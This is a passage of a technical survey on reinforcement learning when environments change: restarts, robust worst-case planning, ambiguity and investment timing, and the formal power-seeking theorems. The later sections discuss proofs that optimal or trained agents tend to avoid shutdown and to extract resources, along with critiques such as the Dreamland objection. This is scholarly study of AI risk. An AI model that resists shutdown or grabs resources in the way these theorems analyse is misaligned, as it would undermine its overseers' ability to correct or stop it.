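*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the restarts in an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB less wasteful. On a fixed schedule, RestartQ-UCB resets its estimate of every action's value to the highest possible level. It has a good worst-case bound, but each restart discards everything it has learned, sometimes when nothing has changed. The paper's partial restart raises each estimate only by the most that the true value could have changed, which the agent can calculate if it knows the variation budgets.

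Their adaptive restart compares what the agent expects to earn with and without relearning. Suppose the agent once earned up to 100 per block of episodes but now earns 70, and relearning takes one block, in which it earns 20. With *n* blocks left, restarting should bring 20 + 100(*n* − 1) and carrying on should bring 70*n*, so the agent should restart only if more than about 2.7 blocks remain. This is the same kind of calculation as for the test whose benefits must last 20 rounds. But it assumes that the new conditions will last until the end. If the agent expects another change after two blocks, it should carry on.

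Compared with RestartQ-UCB, these changes reduced dynamic regret by up to 74 percent in one simulated environment and up to 91 percent in another. The second environment was designed to be hard to explore, which makes starting from scratch especially wasteful.

Restarts can also discard evidence that the agent will need later. For an agent that keeps such evidence, Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly performance recovers after a change and whether the agent reuses old evidence at the right time, because average reward may not show either.

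### The shape of the change

Two environments with the same variation budget can differ greatly in how hard they are to track. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) treats a changing MDP as a path and describes it by three quantities. The path's length is the total change in rewards and transitions, weighted by their effect on value. Its curvature measures how much the speed of change varies, as when conditions oscillate. The third quantity measures near-ties between actions, where a slight change can alter which action is best.

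They prove that the values of the best policy can move by at most

length/(1 − γ)² + curvature/(1 − γ)³ + a penalty for near-ties,

where γ is the discount factor. At a γ of 0.9, the first two terms multiply length by 100 and curvature by 1,000. At 0.99, the multipliers are 10,000 and 1,000,000. These are upper limits, but they suggest how sensitive long-term plans can be to drift: a small change in the transition function affects every later step, and a patient agent gives those steps more weight.

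When two actions are nearly tied, an agent may keep switching between them, or may stay with one after the gap has widened. This problem is less obvious because choosing the slightly worse action does little harm at the time. Zhang and colleagues built agents that estimate the three quantities from recent experience and adjust how fast they learn or how far ahead they search. These agents had lower dynamic regret than similar agents with fixed settings, and the gains were largest when conditions oscillated or the best action often changed.

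### Updating a plan after one small change

An agent that knows exactly what has changed still has to work out what to do about it. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines how much computation this takes. The agent has already solved an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and a horizon of *H* steps. Then, for one action in one state, a small amount of probability shifts from one next state to another, and the agent must update its estimate of the best achievable value.

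They proved that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, the average update over a long sequence of such changes takes almost *S* × *A* × *H* computational steps in the worst case. The agent might then do just as well to solve the whole problem again.

The proof turns a hard problem about sets into an MDP. Given two collections of a million sets each, the problem is to tell whether any set in the first contains a set from the second, or whether every pair barely overlaps. Under SETH, no algorithm can do much better than checking all trillion pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng built the first collection into the MDP, then used small changes to insert the second collection's sets one at a time. After each insertion, the best achievable value shows whether any set in the first collection contains the new one. This takes a little more than a million changes, so if the whole problem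 needs about a trillion steps, each update must take close to a million steps on average.

Handling a new action is much easier than handling a change to existing ones. An agent can update an approximate solution in time that depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. This makes some sense because, as in Kreps's work, an extra option can never make the agent worse off, so values never fall, whereas changes to existing actions can make them rise and fall repeatedly.

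SETH is a conjecture about *k*-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most *k* variables each. It holds roughly that for large *k* no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. As *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that take time 2^*o*(*n*), where the exponent *o*(*n*) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bound therefore no longer follows.

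The refutation doesn't provide a fast way to update values either, because the proof showed that fast updates would lead to a fast algorithm for *k*-SAT, not the other way round. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results that depended on the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also makes no practical difference to solving *k*-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

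### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Most of these regret bounds don't cover irreversible choices. In a bandit problem, every action is available again in the next round. Nonaka and colleagues and Shisher and colleagues both divide time into episodes, and when each episode starts anew, a mistake can affect only the rest of the current one. Cheung and colleagues don't use episodes, but they assume that every state can be reached from every other at every moment. The trader's harbour would violate that assumption, because the trader can't get back from it, so the diameter is infinite.

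Researchers need some assumption of this kind. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step where it is, and a one-way door leads to a room that pays either 1 or 0 per step forever. The agent can find out which only by going through. It earns 0.5 less per step than it would with the better choice if it stays when the room is good or goes through when the room is bad. If it decides by tossing a coin, its expected loss is 0.25 per step, whichever kind of room it is. No learning method can make the average loss shrink towards zero for both kinds of room, however long it runs.

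Bounded travel time also makes the agent's position matter much less. If the dynamics stay fixed, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the diameter is 10, an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in 10 steps on average. Being in the wrong place therefore reduces its total reward by at most about 10, which is negligible over a million steps. The comparator ρ*ₜ is the same wherever the agent is, so it doesn't reflect any advantage of being at the junction instead of the harbour. Reversibility still has some effect through the factor *D*, since the regret bound is larger when journeys are longer. But the bound only limits the loss, and doesn't measure what an agent should give up to keep its options open.

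Zhang and colleagues' result about how values change holds even when journeys between states are long and the agent never gets a fresh start. But it concerns the best an agent could do from each state, so an agent in a trap may accurately estimate how little it can still earn.

The assumption of bounded travel time suits many of the applications Cheung and colleagues have in mind. A company that fails to sell a used car at today's auction can offer it again tomorrow, and an advertiser that has spent its budget will get a new one. But the assumption fails for the forest planner, who can't clear the land to see what happens and then restore the forest. An agent facing an irreversible choice needs probabilities for its outcomes, a way to learn about them without making the choice, or a rule for planning against the worst case.

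## Planning for the worst case when the dynamics are uncertain

A planner who can't assign a single probability to each outcome can still compare plans by how badly they could turn out. This is useful in practice because, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) explain in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often far from accurate.

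A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones. The planner values each policy at its lowest expected reward under any function in the set, then picks the policy with the highest value. This is like playing against an opponent, called nature in this literature, who sees the policy and then chooses the most harmful transition function in the set.

### The robust Bellman equation

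In an ordinary MDP, the planner can work backwards with the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved a version for robust MDPs:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)],

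where *P*(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state after action *a* in state *s*. The planner finds the worst probabilities for each action, and then the action that does best against them.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that the extra minimization adds practically no computation when the sets are based on statistical estimates. In Iyengar's tests, the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

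The equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for other states and actions or at later times. Nature's choice then becomes what *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls a local optimization problem, which the planner can solve for one state and action at a time.

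Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes three problems that can arise without rectangularity. The best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. There may be no policy that is best for every starting distribution. Even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. He also shows that rectangularity is, in a sense, the weakest assumption that rules these problems out.

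### When nature has too much freedom

Rectangularity can make the planner guard against things that can't happen. Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and reveals its exact colour later. Suppose between 20 and 40 of the balls are blue. The chance of red is one third whatever the mixture, but a rectangular set allows one mixture for the announcement and another for the final colour. The ball is not green with probability 50/90 if 20 balls are blue, and a ball that isn't green is red with probability 30/70 if 40 are blue. Multiplying these gives a 24 percent chance of red instead of one third.

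Rectangularity can also remove the value of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which is better. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. If the actions' effects never change, the agent can choose at random once, see which state follows, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected total of 4.3. If nature can swap the two actions before every choice, the first result doesn't help with later choices, and the agent can guarantee only 2.4, by choosing at random each time. The agent gains the difference of 1.9 by using what it learned from the first choice in later ones.

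How well the assumption fits therefore depends on how fast conditions change. Iyengar suggests that it may suit road traffic, because delays can shift before a driver returns to the same junction. It suits data networks less well, because messages move so fast that conditions may not have changed by the time one returns to the same point. This matters only for agents that adapt. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, he proves that its worst case is equally bad whether conditions can change along the way or are fixed at the start.

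### Three uncertain steps or a sure payoff

Suppose an agent can win a prize of 1 by completing three steps, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 1. If any step fails, the agent gets nothing. It could instead commit now to a guaranteed 0.6. In the worst case all three probabilities are 0.8, so the plan is worth 0.8³ = 0.512 and the agent should commit. A two-step plan would be worth 0.8² = 0.64, which is better than committing. Worst-case planning reduces the value of long plans more than short ones because it assumes the lowest probability of success at every step.

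If the plan also has fallback exits, the agent can leave through any exit that is still open when a step fails, and collect 0.5. One open exit is enough to raise the plan's worst-case value to 0.512 + 0.488 × 0.5 = 0.756. In the table, nature can still lower all three step probabilities, and the number of exits it can block varies.

| Number of exits | Nature can block all of them | Nature can block two | Nature can block one |
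|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

If nature can block every exit, the agent should commit no matter how many exits there are. If nature can block only two, the first two exits add nothing, the third adds 0.244 and the fourth adds nothing. With the trader's roads, by contrast, each extra road that closed independently would add something, though less than the one before.

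The limit may also cover steps and exits together. Suppose there is one exit, and nature can act three times, each time either lowering one step's probability to 0.8 or blocking the exit. If nature has to choose in advance, the worst case is a blocked exit and two damaged steps, which leaves the plan worth 0.64. Without the exit, nature would damage three steps and the plan would be worth 0.512. The exit raises the worst-case value even though it is blocked, because blocking it uses up an action that would otherwise damage a step.

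If nature can decide as the agent goes along, it does better by waiting to see whether a step fails before blocking the exit. The plan is then worth 0.576, so the agent should take the 0.6 after all.

The planner can still work backwards in such problems by including the remaining damage budget in the state. In *A Dynamic Programming Approach for a Class of Robust Optimization Problems*, Agra, Santos and colleagues (2016) use dynamic programming to find the worst case under this general kind of budget.

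### Change at a limited speed

There may instead be a limit on how fast the environment can change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows the current transition function and its maximum rate of drift, but not the direction. They measure drift by how much probability moves and how far, so moving probability to a nearby state counts as less drift than moving the same amount to a distant one.

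In the three-step example, suppose every step would be certain to succeed if taken today, and the probability of success can fall by at most 0.1 per step. The worst case is then 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the plan is better than the sure 0.6. The probabilities over the whole plan still range from 0.8 to 1, but the probability can't fall to 0.8 until the third step.

Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent takes the best action at each turn and the environment then drifts in the worst way the limit allows. After each real move, the agent observes the new transition function and plans again. To keep the search manageable, they limit how far each future transition function can be from today's, but not how far it can be from the one just before it. The search can therefore include changes that are faster than the real environment allows. Even so, the computation grows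 exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

They tested the algorithm on a grid with a goal on each side of the start and holes that end the run with a penalty. The goal on the right was closer. Sideways moves were reliable at first but could become slippery on either side. A planner that assumed the initial conditions would last always went right, while the worst-case planner went left, to the safer goal. The worst-case planner did better when the right side became slippery and worse when the left side did, and its results varied less overall. In the worst 5 percent of runs, it did better on average than even a planner that knew how the grid would change, because that planner was maximizing its average reward.

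Here the cautious choice was a longer route, whereas in the three-step example it was an early commitment. Worst-case planning leads to whichever choice is less exposed to the changes the planner considers possible, which is not always the more flexible one.

### Ambiguity can delay or hasten investment

For this reason, economists have reached opposite conclusions about how ambiguity affects when firms invest. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity makes firms wait longer. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, showed that it can also make them invest sooner.

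The $800 widget factory, whose widgets will sell for either $150 or $50 next year, can produce both results. Suppose the firm used to put the chance of a price rise at 50 percent, but now knows only that it is between 35 and 65 percent, and plans for 35. Suppose also that a buyer may offer $1,100 for a finished factory today, with no promise about next year.

| | Chance of a rise is 50% | Chance is 35–65%, worst case |
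|---|---|---|
| Build now and keep the factory | $300 | $150 |
| Build now and sell it to the buyer | $300 | $300 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | $386 | $270 |

If there is no buyer, ambiguity strengthens the case for waiting. It lowers the value of building by $150 but the value of waiting by only $116, because a firm that waits can still avoid the low price. This is the situation in Nishimura and Ozaki's model, where the profits from the finished project are ambiguous. If there is a buyer, the firm is in the same position as the fund manager offered a known return. Ambiguity then lowers only the value of waiting, so the firm should build at once.

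Miao and Wang give a similar example of early investment. A project that costs 145 has just risen in value to 150, and may rise again. An investor who thinks another rise has an even chance values waiting at 8 and turns down the immediate profit of 5. One who fears that the chance may be only a quarter values waiting at 4 and takes the 5. When Miao and Wang also make the project's later profits ambiguous, in a model with a particular set of possible distributions, investors wait longer. In the published version, *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, Miao and Wang (2011) conclude that the effect depends on how ambiguous the payoffs from investing and from waiting each are.

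The same reasoning applies to a firm that is losing money and may close. It should close sooner if its future profits become more ambiguous, but stay open longer if the ambiguity is about what it could get for its assets.

Nishimura and Ozaki found that ambiguity, like volatility, leads a firm to wait, but unlike volatility, it makes the investment opportunity less valuable. In their continuous-time model, the firm knows the volatility of profits, σ, but is unsure of the trend, and plans for one that is lower by κσ, where κ measures the ambiguity. With an interest rate of 4 percent, 20 percent volatility and no trend, the firm should invest once yearly profit reaches 8 percent of the cost. If κ is 0.1, the trend may be as low as −2 percent, and the firm should wait until profit reaches about 9.5 percent. The multiple in the investment rule falls from 2 to 1.6 even though the required profit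 rises, because the firm now uses the project's worst-case value, which is lower for any given profit.

### The objection that likelihood is ignored

Planning for the worst case means treating the worst possibility as if it were certain. As *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* explains, the result then depends only on the range of possible outcomes. In the three-step example, suppose each probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, independently of the others. The worst-case planner still takes the 0.6, even though the plan is worth 0.729 on average and the probabilities make it worth less than 0.6 only about 5 percent of the time.

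One reply is to base the set on data, which excludes very unlikely transition functions. Iyengar uses confidence regions, which contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence and shrink as observations accumulate. If each step has succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, his method gives a lower limit of about 0.84 at 95 percent confidence, and the plan is worth 0.585. If each has succeeded in 360 of 400 trials, the lower limit is about 0.87 and the plan is worth 0.657. With the extra data, the planner would choose the plan over the commitment, although the observed success rate is the same. These values are still cautious, because all three steps are unlikely to be at their lower limits together.

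In Iyengar's simulations of an agent deciding when to stop, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were correct. In the worst case within the 95 percent confidence region for those probabilities, it earned more than 2.5 times as much as the ordinary policy. The two policies seemed to differ in only a few critical states. Iyengar describes these experiments as preliminary. The 95 percent confidence level also assumes that the dynamics have not changed since the data were collected. If they drift, the planner has to discard old observations or widen the region.

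The other reply is to limit how much damage the planner assumes nature can do. This brings likelihood back, but more roughly. A planner who assumes that nature can block at most two of three exits has decided that losing all three is too unlikely to plan for. That may be reasonable if the exits close for unrelated reasons, but not if one storm could close them all.

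## What the power-seeking theorems prove for fixed environments

In the power-seeking theorems, an observer knows the transition function, which never changes, but doesn't know the agent's goal. A planner who prepares for the worst case, by contrast, knows the goal but is unsure of the dynamics. The theorems grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

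*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The strength of this result depends on how the paper defines "options" and "most".

### Measuring what an agent can do from a state

In the main example, an agent starts at a fork and can go left, go right or shut down. The room on the right has two spots, and the agent can stay in either forever or move between them. The room on the left also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other each time it enters. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

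A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted by a factor of γ per step. If γ is 0.9, an agent that has shut down makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to the shutdown state. An agent that alternates between the two spots on the left makes about 5.3 discounted visits to the spot where it starts and 4.7 to the other. The policy's value is the sum over all states of discounted visits times reward.

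The set of visit distributions available from a state *s*, written *F*(*s*), describes everything the agent can achieve from there. The shutdown state has one visit distribution. The left-hand spot where the agent can stay has two, and each spot on the right has three: stay, alternate, or move to the other spot and stay there. Alternating on the right is never the only best plan, because one of the two spots always gives at least as much reward as the other. Turner and colleagues call such a plan dominated and can ignore it.

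They then define the POWER of a state as

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the value of the best policy, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

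Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. From a spot on the right, the agent can settle in whichever of the two spots has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. The left-hand spot where the agent can stay has a POWER between these two values, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

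If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states have nearly the same POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, their POWER differs by at most 0.01. A large difference in POWER between neighbouring states therefore suggests that moving from one to the other is hard to undo.

POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, somebody buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, although few people would say the buyer has that power. POWER depends on the distribution of rewards as well, so if only shutdown ever earns a reward, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

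### What "most" means

The optimality probability of an action is the probability, over a distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes that action. This too depends on the distribution, so Turner and colleagues count permutations to avoid relying on a particular distribution.

Suppose the trader at the fork between harbour and junction now wants to settle somewhere for good and cares only about the long-run average daily reward. The harbour and the two market towns have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A market town has the highest reward in four of the six orders, so going to the junction is optimal in those four and going to the harbour is optimal in the other two.

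Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function, or of a distribution over reward functions, as the set of all versions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second, not counting ties.

"Most" can therefore mean exactly half. In the two-room example, suppose one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Going right is better for three of the eight possible positions of the reward, going left is better for three, and neither is better for two. The count also weights every permutation equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

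### Two theorems and one swap

The first main result, Proposition 6.9, holds at every discount factor. It compares two actions at the same state and requires that the futures following one contain a relabelled copy of the futures following the other. The relabelling may only swap pairs of states, and it must match the visit distributions exactly, including their timing. The right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room.

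Under this condition, the action with more futures tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't return to the fork after taking the other action. It also tends to be optimal if no third action at the fork leads to any of the states the two actions can reach.

The proof swaps the rewards of matched states. Take any reward function for which going left is better than going right, and exchange the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right. The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could have earned on the left. Anything it can still earn on the left, it could previously have earned on the right. The best values therefore satisfy

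new right ≥ old left > old right ≥ new left,

so going right is now better. Swapping again restores the original function, which means that no two functions favouring left share the same partner. Every vote for left has its own vote for right, and left can't win the count. Going right also offers a useful plan with no counterpart on the left, so in some orbits it wins outright.

Exact matches between sets of futures are rare. The trader, for example, reaches the harbour in one day but a market town in two, so no relabelling makes the futures match. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the trader's home, the harbour, the junction and the two towns each get one of the rewards 10, 9, 6, 0 and 0. The harbour is the better choice in 32 of the 60 possible arrangements, even though it leads to only one place to settle.

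The second main result, Theorem 6.13, covers more environments because it ignores how an agent reaches its long-run behavior. It applies only to agents that maximize their long-run average reward, and it compares sets of recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and the other distributions worth choosing share no states with either set, agents tend to end up in the larger one.

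It follows that such agents tend not to stay forever in any given state when they could stay in others instead. Shutdown is a terminal state, which an agent can't leave, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, going left at one point means being caught by a ghost, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. With the game's dynamics fixed, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score. The theorem concerns only where agents end up, so they may still take an unexpected route or pause in a state before moving on.

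The same reasoning can favour harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options.

### Where the proofs need fixed dynamics

The set *F*(*s*) depends on the state but not on the date. If the roads from the junction will close next month, the junction offers different futures now than it will then. The junction therefore has no single set of visit distributions, and so no single POWER.

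Turner and colleagues also build *F*(*s*) only from policies that always take the same action in the same state. In a fixed MDP, this restriction doesn't lower the best achievable return, because every reward function has an optimal policy of this kind. But suppose a river is safe to cross only in winter, when it is frozen. A traveller on the bank should cross in winter and wait in summer, which a policy that depends only on the traveller's location can't do.

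Theorem 6.13 also needs the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state to exist. Under a fixed transition function, it does. It may not exist if the transitions change. For example, if the only road out of a junction leads to one town for a day, then to another for two days, then to the first for four days, and so on, the share of a repeat traveler's trips that end in the first town keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The idea of a place where an agent can stay forever also assumes that staying will always be possible.

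Finally, the proof swaps each reward only once, so the same matching of states has to work at every step. If the left-hand spot that the agent must leave changed overnight, a swap based on today's matching could move a high reward to a spot with a different role tomorrow, which would break the chain of inequalities. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need another proof.

### When the state with more POWER is not chosen

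The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3. Rewards are again independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1. Going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and going north-east with a probability of 2/3.

One layout that produces these numbers has three places where the agent can stay forever. One is the northern state, and the other two lie beyond the north-eastern state. The agent can reach all three from the north, because it can continue from there to the north-eastern state, and the best of three rewards averages 3/4. But the northern state is the best place only one time in three, and going north is a detour the rest of the time.

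POWER measures how much an agent could gain on average, while optimality probability measures how often an action is best. Neither result rules out the detour. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the extra step breaks the match it requires, and Theorem 6.13 compares destinations, not the first steps towards them.

The forest planner kept options open because new information might arrive. In these theorems, the agent already knows its goal and the dynamics, so it has nothing to learn and its quasi-option value is zero. It picks a destination and goes there. The observer expects it to head for the larger set of options only because that set is more likely to contain the destination.

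### Resources and learned goals

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly. It divides a universe into regions, each with its own fixed transition function. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of every region, and resources from one region allow it to take more actions in others. An agent that doesn't care about a region will always extract some of its resources if it can do so without a lasting loss and they would make a better outcome possible elsewhere.

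An agent that cares a little about the state of a region will also take resources from it if the gain is large enough. Suppose those resources raise the value of the best outcome elsewhere from 50 to 60. If the state of the region can change the agent's total by at most 8, every optimal plan takes resources from it. If it can change the total by 15, the theorem doesn't determine whether optimal plans do so.

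In the paper's illustration, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy that it can use to change a 0 to a 1 elsewhere. If it values only 1s in other regions and there are enough 0s to change, it burns all but at most one of the bits in the region it doesn't care about, irreversibly destroying options there to gain options elsewhere.

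Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their model as simple. The agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly and is not part of the environment. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that such results concern how an agent trades one value off against another, and so add little to familiar debates about those trade-offs. The theorem does leave open how much a real agent would care about the region where people live.

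Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked what goals an agent might learn in training. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent may learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

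They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Swapping the rewards of unvisited states leaves its training behaviour optimal. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit often enough produces a goal that makes it avoid shutdown. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals make the agent avoid shutdown, or 90 percent if there are nine. This result uses a theorem from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which doesn't require the agent to be optimal, only that a change of goal can redirect its choice.

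Krakovna and Kramar's result is closer to how people train agents, but it assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from all the compatible ones. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving the terminal state's reward, so shutdown is at a greater disadvantage in Krakovna and Kramar's model.

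### Dreamland and the counting of states

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether we can predict what an agent will do by counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it.

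Defenders of the theorems then face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy substitute for a shutdown button. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does. In that case, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but thinks it gives up the argument from counting states.

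The best defence is to accept the second reply and count states differently. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and there are 10 places outside where an agent could stay. If all 110 rewards are independent, Dreamland contains the best one 91 percent of the time. If every way of counting sheep gives the same reward, Dreamland counts as a single state and is best only 9 percent of the time. Extra options add little when their values move together, as with roads that the same storm can close. If a model merges states that no plausible goal would distinguish, Dreamland becomes another form of shutdown, and the theorems again imply that avoiding it is optimal for most goals.

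This rescues the conclusion but weakens the claim that it follows from the structure of the environment alone. Someone has to decide which differences between states an agent's goals are likely to reflect, and the theorems don't determine that. The same judgment is needed for the places outside, since an agent that is indifferent between them also has fewer real options than the count suggests. It seems reasonable to expect the goals people train into agents to distinguish more finely between states of the outside world than between ways of counting sheep, but that is a judgment about training.

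Thorstad also doubts that permuting an agent's goals shows which goals it could easily have had. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't become more likely to harm her just because there are many ways to do so. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their own results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Even an agent that preserves its options may have no reason to disempower people, since doing so could also remove options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues. And *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, in which case a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict which one the agent will choose.

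## Power-seeking when transitions change over time

No published power-seeking theorem appears to cover a transition function that changes over time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetrically distributed rewards, learned goals that are compatible with training, and small grid worlds. Changing dynamics are not on the list. Thorstad notes that most of the theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model, in which the dynamics never change. The arguments below about recasting a changing environment and closing exits are therefore original, though they start from the published theorems.

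### Turning a changing environment into a fixed one

The theorems hold for any fixed MDP with finitely many states, so they can also cover a changing environment if the state includes the season, the visible regime or the number of steps left. With a limited number of steps, they apply this way even if the dynamics differ at every step.

This solves the problem of the river that freezes in winter. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* treats a policy for changing dynamics as a collection of policies, one for each time, and proves that at least one optimal policy is deterministic. In the enlarged model, "cross in winter and wait in summer" is an ordinary policy. When the seasons repeat, the share of time the traveller spends in each place in each season also converges, as Theorem 6.13 requires.

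When the horizon is finite and every journey ends in the same "finished" state, all policies have the same long-run behaviour, so Theorem 6.13 can't be used to distinguish between them. The theorem becomes informative if the agent instead stays forever in whichever place it has reached by the deadline.

The theorems don't cover hidden regimes, because they assume finitely many states, and planning with probabilities for each regime requires infinitely many. Turner and colleagues leave partially observed environments to future work. If nobody knows how the transitions change, there is no transition function to apply the theorems to.

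### Whether rewards depend on the date

In the enlarged model, a reward function can give the same place different rewards at different times. The old theorems apply without modification if the agent's goals can vary this way, but they may not if rewards depend on the place alone.

Suppose a herder must choose permanently between living on a farm and migrating. The farm is usable all year. A migrating herder spends every summer in the only summer pasture and every winter in one of two winter pastures. The seasons are equally long, and the herder cares only about the long-run average reward.

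If rewards can depend on the season, we can swap "farm in summer" with "summer pasture in summer", and "farm in winter" with one of the winter pastures in winter. The swap turns life on the farm into one of the two migration routes, so by Theorem 6.13 migration tends to be optimal.

If rewards depend only on the place, the farm has a single reward, which can't be swapped with the rewards of two pastures at once. Suppose the four places have rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order. Staying at the farm is better than migrating in 14 of the 24 possible orders, even though migration offers more options. For example, a farm worth 9 is better than a summer pasture worth 10 followed by a winter pasture worth 7, which average 8.5.

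The theorem still holds for the enlarged model, but its conclusion is about a majority of all rearrangements of the rewards, and most rearrangements make a place's reward depend on the season. The conclusion need not hold for a majority of the few rearrangements that give each place the same reward in every season.

The swapping argument works for rewards that depend only on the place if one matching of places fits every season. If the migrants' road also led to a second farm that was usable all year, we could swap the two farms, and leaving the first farm would again tend to be optimal. Using the same matching in every season is a stricter condition than those in the original theorems, and it gets harder to meet as the number of phases grows. Whether we need it depends on whether the agent's rewards change with the season. A skier wants to be in a mountain village in winter but not in summer,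 while a collector may value a vase equally all year.

### Exits that may close

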